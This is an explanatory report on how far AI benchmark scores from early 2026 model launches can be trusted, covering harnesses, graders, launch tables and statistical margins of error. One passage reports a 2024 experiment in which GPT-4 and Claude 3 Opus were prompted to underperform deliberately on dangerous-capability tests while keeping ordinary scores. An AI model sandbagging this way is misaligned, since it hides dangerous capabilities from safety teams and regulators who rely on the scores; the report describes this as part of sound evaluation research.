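# Benchmarks for frontier AI models in early 2026 and how far their scores can be trusted

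## How a benchmark score is produced

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers and companies use to compare models. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that held a levelling rod and served as the reference point for measuring heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). An AI benchmark similarly gives all models the same tasks, so a difference between two scores ought to come from the models.

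Benchmark scores have changed the direction of AI research before. In 1987, a speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, and the result helped bring on 25 lean years for AI research. In 2012, a neural network easily won on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, and the deep learning boom began. John Pavlus describes both cases in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a new book on benchmarks.

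### One item, from bug report to score

The coding benchmark SWE-bench illustrates how a score is produced, because every step is public. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took their items from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report bugs there (as "issues"), programmers propose changes to the code ("pull requests"), and each project's maintainers decide whether to accept them. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the code works. Then they ran those tests before and after each fix, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 items. Model announcements came to quote a smaller version, described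 in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), with 500 of these items that professional programmers had screened for fairness.

One item in that subset concerns sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that its `kernS` function crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The harness, the software that runs the test, gives the model this report and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. The model has to find the fault and write a patch, a file listing the lines to change. Codebases in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines and the human fixes average 33, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

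The model never sees the tests. After it submits its patch, the harness applies the patch to the old code and runs two sets of tests. Tests labelled FAIL_TO_PASS failed before the human fix and passed after it; here, the test checks that `kernS` turns the input into 2x/(x−1). Tests labelled PASS_TO_PASS passed before and after the human fix, and they catch a patch that breaks something else. The median item has 51 of these tests. The patch can differ from the human fix, but it gets no credit unless every test in both sets passes.

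The score is then the number of items solved divided by the number attempted. Claude 2, the best model in the original 2023 results, scored 1.96%, or about 45 of 2,294 items. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 33.2%, or 166 items, on the 500-item version, where each item is worth 0.2 percentage points.

### Five places for an error to get in

A benchmark score depends on the test items, the harness, the model's settings, the grader and the averaging. A fault in any of them changes the score, and readers can't tell from the score alone where the fault lies.

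A capable model can fail an item because the bug report leaves out necessary information, and a weak model can pass one because the bug and its fix were in its training data.

If a harness fails to install the project properly, the tests fail however good the patch is. A better harness can also raise a model's score substantially. OpenAI compared published results on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-item subset, and found that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness that only fetched relevant files for the model, and 28.3% with another called CodeR.

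Settings control, among other things, how much text the model may read and how much reasoning it may do before it answers, so the same model can get different scores on the same items. Jimenez and colleagues tested Claude 2 with three limits on the amount of text. It solved 1.96% of the items with up to 13,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 1.22% with up to 50,000, even though the larger limit made it more likely that the text included the files that needed repair. The headline figure was the best of the three scores, but the researchers also published the other two, which not everyone does.

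The grader can reject good work. In another SWE-bench item, a user reported that the `copy` option in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had no effect. The hidden test requires the repaired code to issue a warning with exact wording, including version numbers. The project's programmers chose that wording in a later discussion that the model cannot see, so a sensible repair would almost certainly fail. OpenAI's 2024 screening was meant to remove items like this one. *The Automated Understudy* recounts that OpenAI's own audits in February and July 2026 still found plenty of broken items in SWE-bench Verified and in the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as its successor.

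The essay *Benchmarking Culture* argues that an evaluation needs numbers to be fair to everyone, and an average over many cases to cover varied situations. But an average depends on the mix of cases. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, contains 332 about mental health, according to *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026). Of those, 26.8% concern postpartum depression and 0.9%, or three conversations, concern psychosis. A model could handle all three dangerously and its overall score would barely move. The measured gap between mental health scores and overall scores was small, between −0.034 and +0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, but three test cases are too few to show that models handle psychosis safely.

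### Four kinds of grader

The oldest way to grade is with an answer key. MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 everyday prompts, are both graded this way. In one sample prompt from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and the correct answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". Anyone can rerun such a test cheaply and get the same marking, but every question needs a short answer that somebody already knows.

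Programs can check work that has no single right answer. SWE-bench, for example, accepts any patch that makes the tests pass, including one that no human thought of. The accuracy of the grading therefore depends on the tests, which can reject valid patches if they are too strict or accept incorrect ones if they are too loose.

Arena sites rate models by users' votes, without an answer key. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks the better one. The site turns many such votes into ratings on the Elo system, which is also used in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated D points above its rival should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. *Benchmarks 201*, from Latent Space, relays a description of arenas as "sociological experiments" that reveal more about users' tastes than about models'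 abilities. It also cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which people sometimes preferred a flattering, well-written answer to a correct one. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because nobody knows who voted on what.

Experts usually grade work such as a legal memo or a treatment plan, either against written criteria or by comparing it with a professional's. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other, so developers have a reason to use another model as the judge. Hardt warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that model judges are biased towards their own outputs. Statisticians can correct for some of this bias with a sample of human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number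 of human judgments, so model grading helps least with the newest and strongest models, where it is most needed.

### What a percentage means

A pass rate is the share of items that a model solves, with one attempt at each unless the table gives another rule. Models usually answer a little differently every time, so one attempt is a sample of what the model can do. If a model has a 90% chance of solving an item on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it five times in a row is only 59%. Google built Humanity's First Exam to measure whether a model gets simple things right every time.

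To judge whether 80% is a high score, a reader needs a human baseline, which is the score that people get on the same items under known conditions. This baseline can be below 100% even when humans wrote the reference solutions. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than all 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. Its programmers estimated that 196 of the items would take under 15 minutes and 45 would take over an hour, but these estimates assumed that the engineer would find the solution. A claim that a model has reached "human level" therefore depends on which humans took the test and how long they had.

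It also matters who ran the test. A self-reported score comes from the model's developer, who picks the harness and settings and has a product to sell. An independent score comes from an outside organisation, ideally one that runs every model the same way. Outsiders can check a developer's figure only if they can repeat the procedure, and often they can't. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts to replicate the results. No more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

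### When the test measures something else

A score can pass all these checks and still mislead if the test has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. For example, a law graduate who passes the bar exam has probably also learned other skills, such as how to read a contract or listen to a client. A language model can pass through recall and fluent prose, which language models are good at. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Eriksson and colleagues, object that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day".

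Sometimes the mismatch becomes apparent only when someone examines the data. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the tube. Untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most, don't have one. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

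Language models make this problem harder because they may recognise the type of question. In one item from the bias test BBQ, John and Mary are going to the gym, and the model must choose who is stronger: John, Mary, or unknown. The correct answer is "unknown". Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argues in TecnoAndroid's *Benchmark IA sotto accusa* that a prejudiced model will pass if it recognises the trick question, while an unprejudiced model that misses the trick will fail and be labelled "biased".

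This problem gets worse as the ability being tested gets broader. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare tests of "general" ability to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that promises to display everything in the world. The museum has rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. They object to the label "general" but accept that such tests are useful. The first two recommendations in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, are to define the phenomenon and then to measure only that.

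### Who relies on the scores

Buyers want a quick answer when a new model comes out, and one participant in Epoch AI's *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed* expects that demand alone to keep benchmarks in use, whatever their flaws. Investors also follow the scores. Hardt notes that technology executives recite their MMLU results to shareholders, and that an upset on reasoning benchmarks once shook global stock markets.

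Developers also use benchmarks to judge how dangerous their models are. In 2024 OpenAI included SWE-bench in the tests for its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling risky capabilities, because a model that can do software engineering on its own might do other things on its own. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks in several places, including the accuracy and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems and the procedure for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

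Buyers lose money when a score is too high, but a score that is too low is worse for a safety team or a regulator because it makes a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI said it repaired SWE-bench because broken items made models look less capable than they were. A developer might also deliberately seek a low score to keep a model below a regulatory threshold. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on ordinary tests.

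### Old doubts and a proposed repair

None of these worries is new. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about the failings of benchmarks. More than half dated from 2023 or later. The reviewers started from well-known critiques and followed the citations, so their collection shows what critics object to but not how common each fault is. They conclude that benchmarks are not fit to be the only, or even the main, basis for the assurances policymakers want.

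Hardt accepts nearly all of the critics' objections. Quanta Magazine sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke the statistical rules by reusing public test sets for years, and the field advanced anyway. His explanation is that model rankings remain valid even when absolute scores do not. Researchers once built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but full of noisy web material, and trained the important image models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. This evidence suggests that a benchmark can support the claim that one model is better than another, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a model will succeed 80% of the time in another setting.

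Hardt does not think that language models inherit this stability. Image models in the ImageNet era all trained on the same data. Language models train on vast, undisclosed collections of text, and one may have had more training relevant to the test than another. He proposes training every model briefly on the same task-specific examples just before the test. That would correct for unequal preparation, but it requires the ability to train every model in the comparison, and an outsider may not be able to train a closed commercial one. It would also measure how well each model performs after the extra training, while a buyer needs to know how it performs as sold.

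## The benchmarks that dominated model launches in early 2026

Companies usually announce a model in a launch post with the headline results. Most also publish a longer system card, model card or technical report, with more results and the conditions of each test. Five releases between February and April 2026 show which benchmarks the leading developers chose to report.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from February, covers more than 25 benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), from the same month, reports six for a model built mainly for programming. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), also from February, lists 16. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March, has several pages of tables. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on April 24. DeepSeek's model card (2026) has no scores, but the technical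 report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares six models on 21 benchmarks.

### What the five launches had in common

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, is the only benchmark that appears under the same name in all five documents. GDPval, a test of professional work, also appears in all five if both of its versions count. OpenAI reports the original, and the other three companies report a variant called GDPval-AA.

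Six benchmarks appear in four of the five: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Pro, BrowseComp, MCP Atlas (multi-step work with software tools) and MRCR (finding the right passage in a very long text). Another five appear in three: SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified, ARC-AGI-2, τ²-bench and MMMU-Pro (college-level questions about images).

Some well-known benchmarks barely appear. Only Anthropic reports AIME, only OpenAI reports FrontierMath, and only DeepSeek reports MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU. None of the five includes a rating from Arena, the best-known site for human votes. The many remaining tests each appear in only one company's results, and range from running a simulated vending machine business (Anthropic) to Chinese trivia (DeepSeek). A few are internal tests that outsiders cannot rerun, such as OpenAI's set of modelling tasks for junior investment bankers.

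Even the popular benchmarks don't always allow a comparison between models. OpenAI replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro for GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic, by contrast, included SWE-bench Pro in its card for Opus 4.5 but left it out of the card for Opus 4.6. So two of the leading coding models of February 2026 launched without scores on the same version of SWE-bench.

### Knowledge and science

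GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Academic researchers wrote the full set and selected for Diamond only the questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. The questions are public, and responses are graded against an answer key.

MMLU-Pro is a larger and broader exam, with about 12,000 public questions on academic subjects. Each question has up to ten answer choices, compared with four in the original MMLU, so guessing raises scores much less. It also uses an answer key.

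The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, created Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. For one published question, the model has to give the number of paired tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Most answers are short, but their wording can vary, so testers commonly use a model to compare each answer with the known one. Anthropic used its older Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this. A model judge has less room for favouritism here than with an essay, because it only decides whether two short answers match.

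Developers report two scores on Humanity's Last Exam, one from the model's own knowledge and reasoning and one with web search and a code interpreter. Opus 4.6 scored 40.0% without tools and 53.1% with them. The score with tools measures something closer to research than to knowledge, and a headline that doesn't specify whether tools were used could refer to either score.

### Mathematics

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading trivial. One 2025 problem is to find the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 has to divide 56. The only bases greater than 9 that satisfy this are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. Claude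 Opus 4.6 scored 99.8% on the 2025 contest. The questions become public after each contest, and Anthropic says contamination may have inflated the score.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned from mathematicians. Epoch keeps most of them private. Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate problems to research-level ones, and Tier 4 contains the most difficult. Each answer is a definite number or other mathematical object, so a program can check it. GPT-5.4 solved 47.6% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 27.1% of those in Tier 4.

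DeepSeek used neither, and its table instead lists newer contests that vary widely in difficulty. The six models scored between 89.4% and 97.7% on a student tournament from February 2026, but between 11.5% and 60.9% on Apex, a collection of especially hard competition problems. A developer can therefore make its model look much better or worse at maths by choosing which contests to report.

### Abstract puzzles

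The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a model picks up a new rule from a few examples. A puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one easy puzzle from the first version, green lines enclose some black squares, and the enclosed squares turn yellow. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules.

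The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, owns the ARC tests and runs the official evaluations on puzzles it keeps private. ARC scores marked "verified" come from these evaluations, which make ARC-AGI-2 the main independently run test in these launch tables. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* launch post lists its ARC-AGI-2 result first. Developers can still train models for the test, because the foundation publishes training puzzles. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles from the first version, though not specifically for the second.

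ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, too late for four of the five launches. It replaces the static grids with small interactive games that have no instructions. A model has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing.

### Coding

SWE-bench Verified is the oldest coding test in these tables. Its 500 items, which include the `kernS` bug in sympy, are all public, and so are the human fixes.

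SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has the same basic design with more varied and generally larger repairs. Launch documents report results on its 731 public items, and Scale AI withholds the rest. OpenAI said it switched because SWE-bench Verified tests only Python, while SWE-bench Pro covers four programming languages and is more resistant to contamination. Scores are far lower than on SWE-bench Verified. In DeepSeek's table, Opus 4.6 solves 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 57.3% of SWE-bench Pro.

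Terminal-Bench 2.0 is broader than either. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute wrote 89 public tasks for the command line, such as compiling an old program from its source code or setting up a web server. The model runs commands and responds to their output until it marks the task complete, and then programs check the result. Because luck can shift the score on only 89 tasks, Anthropic ran every task 15 times, in three batches at different times.

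### Computer and tool use

In OSWorld-Verified, the model receives screenshots of a computer running the Ubuntu operating system and responds with mouse movements and keystrokes to edit documents, browse websites or manage files. Scripts then check whether the resulting files and settings are correct. Academic researchers created the test and published its tasks. Humans in the original study completed 72.4% of them, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March.

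τ²-bench, from the customer-service company Sierra, tests whether a model can deal with a customer and follow company policy at the same time. Another model plays the customer. In the telecom part, for example, the customer has a technical fault, and the model has to talk them through the repair. The tasks are public, and programs do most of the checking. Anthropic left out the airline part because it had found loopholes in the airline's policies that the test's owners had not yet fixed, and OpenAI reported only telecom.

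BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. One sample question asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, received help from ascetics in his backstory and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. Anyone can quickly confirm that Plastic Man fits, but finding him from the clues takes a long search. Testers grade the answers with a model, as in Humanity's Last Exam. The encrypted questions and answers are available online, which is a weakness in a test that requires web search.

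Newer tests, such as Toolathlon, combine many tools in one task. OpenAI and DeepSeek both report Toolathlon scores. In OpenAI's example of a Toolathlon-style task, the model reads emails, extracts the attached homework, uploads it, grades it and enters the marks in a spreadsheet.

### Professional work

GDPval, also from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. The model must produce a piece of work, such as a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a schedule for an urgent care clinic. Professionals in the field compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

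GDPval-AA uses those 220 tasks, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs it and compares models' outputs with each other to produce Elo ratings. A model rated 1,600 usually beats one rated 1,450, but the ratings don't show whether a human would have done better. The ratings also change as the comparison changes. Opus 4.6 has 1,606 points in Google's February table and 1,619 in DeepSeek's April one.

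### Human votes

Arena, formerly LMArena, is the largest site that rates models by users' votes. The five launch documents don't mention it, but the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses it to measure the gap between companies' models. Arena suits that purpose because it has rated models from nearly every developer in the same way since 2023.

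### The best scores

The scores below come mainly from the five launch documents, with some higher scores from two other sources. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* gives Google's results for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode he reports turned out to be Gemini 3.1 Pro with a different configuration. All Things How, a technology website, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, an April model. The comparison leaves out Opus 4.7's other results and two more April models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, so the highest score on each benchmark at the end of April was at least the figure given here.

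| Benchmark | Launch documents (of 5) | Best score | Model | Date (2026) | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 94.4% | GPT-5.4 Pro | March | OpenAI |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 | 91.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | April | Unclear; published by DeepSeek |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 4 | 48.4% | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February | Google |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 4 | 58.7% | GPT-5.4 Pro | March | OpenAI |
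| AIME 2025 | 1 | 99.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Anthropic |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 1 | 50.0% | GPT-5.4 Pro | March | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 1 | 38.0% | GPT-5.4 Pro | March | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 | 84.6% | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February | ARC Prize Foundation |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 87.6% | Claude Opus 4.7 | April | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 4 | 58.6% | Kimi K2.6 | April | Unclear; published by DeepSeek |
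| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 77.3% | GPT-5.3-Codex | February | OpenAI |
| OSWorld-Verified | 3 | 75.0% | GPT-5.4 | March | OpenAI |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 3 | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| BrowseComp | 4 | 89.3% | GPT-5.4 Pro | March | OpenAI |
| GDPval | 2 | 83.0% wins or ties | GPT-5.4 | March | OpenAI |
| GDPval-AA | 3 | 1,674 Elo | GPT-5.4 | April | Artificial Analysis |
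| Arena (text) | 0 | 1,503 Elo | Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Arena's users |

Outside organizations ran only three of these tests: ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and Arena. Model developers reported nearly all the other scores themselves. The SWE-bench Pro score for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from a table by its rival DeepSeek, which doesn't say where it got the figure.

The record holder is also often not the model that most customers use. GPT-5.4 Pro, which has the top score in five rows, costs $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, 12 times as much as GPT-5.4 at $2.50 and $15. Its advantage over GPT-5.4 varies by test. It scores 38.0% against 27.1% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but only 94.4% against 92.8% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-5.4 does slightly better on GDPval, with 83.0% against 82.0%.

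### From short answers to long tasks

MMLU-Pro, GPQA and AIME are exams in which the model reads a question and gives an answer. Most of the benchmarks that the companies now have in common test the model as an agent, which repeatedly uses tools, looks at the results and decides what to do next until it has finished the task. All six benchmarks in OpenAI's post on GPT-5.3-Codex are of this kind. DeepSeek's table still has 11 rows for knowledge and reasoning, alongside nine for agents.

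Developers had good reasons to move away from exams. The best models were approaching the maximum scores, and companies were now selling agents. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as able to do nearly anything that developers and professionals do on a computer, a claim no multiple-choice test could support.

The drawback of moving from exams to long tasks is that the harness now influences the result much more. In an exam, it does little more than pass on the question and collect the answer, but in a long task it runs every command the model issues and determines what the model sees afterwards. Whoever runs the test has to choose the tools, the time limit, the maximum number of steps and what happens when the record of the work grows too long for the model to read. For coding tasks, DeepSeek gave its model a command line, a file editor, up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of text. For OSWorld,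 Anthropic allowed 100 steps. On BrowseComp, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 use up to 10 million tokens in total, with automatic summaries of its earlier work.

Small differences in error rate add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and one uncorrected slip at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 0.99⁵⁰ of such tasks, or about 61%. If a better harness (the software around the model) halves the error rate, so that each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, the model finishes about 78%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how changing the harness alone could move a score by more than a new model does.

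On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the leading model depends on the harness. Google DeepMind's model card has one row for results with Terminus-2, a harness that works with any company's model, and another for the best result each developer reports with its own harness. With Terminus-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 68.5%, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 65.4% and GPT-5.3-Codex with 64.7%. With OpenAI's own Codex harness, GPT-5.3-Codex scores 77.3% and leads easily. That gain of 12.6 points is more than three times the gap between first and third place with Terminus-2. Anthropic had also found a gain when it tested an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 57.5% with Terminus-2 and 64.7% with OpenAI's harness.

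Changing one tool can move a model's score from below the human score to above it. OpenAI first reported a score of 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, where humans score 72.4%. A month later it reported 74.0% for the same model, because a new option let the model see screenshots at their original resolution. On FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% by itself and 78.3% with a simple tool for cropping images. Human experts scored 77%.

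When a test uses the live web, its conditions change even if the harness stays the same. OpenAI warns that it tested GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp later than GPT-5.2, so the 17-point difference between them also reflects changes in its search system and in the internet.

None of this makes it dishonest for a developer to report scores with its own harness. A programmer who pays for Codex gets the model and the harness together, so 77.3% is the more relevant number. For someone building a product on the model alone, 64.7% is more relevant. Google lists the two kinds of score in separate rows, which is more useful to both readers than a table that combines them in one row.

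### How close the leading models are

The top models' scores on Arena, which are based on votes, have moved closer together. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. A year earlier, the top four models were about 97 points apart. Under the Elo formula, a 97-point lead means winning 64% of contests, while Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning 53%. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 205 points, which corresponds to winning 76%.

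Chinese developers were nearly level too. The best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, which means it would be expected to win 56% of the time. Stanford HAI calls this a lead of 2.7%, but a percentage of an Elo rating means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, trailed by 49 points, up from seven in August 2024.

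According to the same survey, agents improved very quickly but remained unreliable. The best score on OSWorld rose from about 12% to 66.3%, which still meant failing about one task in three. Abilities were also uneven. A Google system reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks scored 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for humans.

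Stanford HAI reports in its survey that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. Nearly matching that baseline doesn't mean that models solved nearly every item. The highest pass rate in the five launch documents, all from 2026, is 81.4%, which Claude Opus 4.6 reached with a specially worded prompt.

Stanford HAI concludes from the crowding of scores that capability no longer clearly separates the leading models, and that cost and reliability will matter more. DeepSeek's table supports the first claim only for some tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all score between 80.2% and 80.8%, a gap of three items in 500. On Apex, a test of hard mathematics, the same four models range from 24.0% to 60.9%, and on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, they range from 36.9% to 75.6%.

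## Saturation and margins of error

Four leading models of early 2026 scored within three items of each other on the 500-item SWE-bench Verified. Their order might well have been different with another 500 bugs.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. The score on the sample is then an estimate of the score on the whole pool, just as a poll of 500 voters is an estimate of how the country will vote. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. If each item counts as either solved or unsolved, it is

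√(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the pass rate and n is the number of items. The estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

For a model that solves 81% of 500 items, the standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19/500) = 0.0175, or 1.75 percentage points, so the 95% margin on its score is about 3.4 points either way. When two such models are compared, the squares of their standard errors add up. The standard error of the difference is √(1.75² + 1.75²), or about 2.5 points, and the 95% margin is about 4.9 points, or 24 items. Two equally good models would differ by three items or more about four times in five, so a gap of a few tenths of a point on this test is not evidence that either model is better.

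The margin depends heavily on the number of items. The table shows the margins that the same formula gives for other benchmarks from the launch announcements, assuming two models with similar scores and one attempt per item.

| Benchmark | Items | Assumed score | 95% margin on a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 91% | 0.7 points |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 89% | 2.4 points |
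| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 48% | 2.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 94% | 4.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 81% | 4.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 68% | 13.7 points |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 90% | 15.2 points |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 50 | 38% | 19.0 points |

Some gaps that look large are within these margins. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38.0% and the ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 27.1%. The Pro version may well be better at research mathematics, but a gap of 11 points on about 50 problems is too small to establish that. On Terminal-Bench, only 3.8 points separated the top three models when they all used the same harness.

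On a 30-question exam like AIME, each question is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error formula breaks down near the top of the scale, where it gives a perfect score an error of zero. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 30 right about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so one perfect score does not quite rule out a true rate of 90%. Claude Opus 4.6's 99.8% must be an average over several attempts, since no single attempt at 30 questions can produce that number. Repeating the exam makes the average steadier but does not increase the number of different questions tested.

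The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and often they aren't. The 2,500 questions in the maths test MGSM are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller corrected for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 items from only 12 software projects, so its true margin may also be wider than 4.9 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

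### Luck between runs

Part of the error comes from the choice of questions and part from the model, which can solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models with two harnesses and two settings for the randomness of the model's word choice, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 items. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

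The runs differed even with the randomness setting at zero, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still introduce small differences. In one item from the web framework Django, two runs of the same model began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

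The standard error above already includes this luck, so adding it again would count it twice. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with one harness, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points at that score. Since (1.5/2.1)² is about a half, roughly half of the variance came from luck between runs and the rest from the choice of items. A tester can reduce the variance from luck by averaging more runs, but needs more items to reduce the rest.

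With typical variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine runs per model to detect a true difference of two points on the same items, and 36 runs to detect one point. They tested weaker models than those launched in early 2026, and stronger models may vary less between runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (September 2026) reports run-to-run noise of 0.87 points for one agent on 200 items of SWE-bench Verified, but 4.00 points for another on 100 items of SWE-bench Pro.

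Some testers repeat their runs, as Anthropic did on Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for the later Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five trials per task. Buyers can also use repeated runs to judge how consistent a model is. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the items at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

### Comparing models item by item

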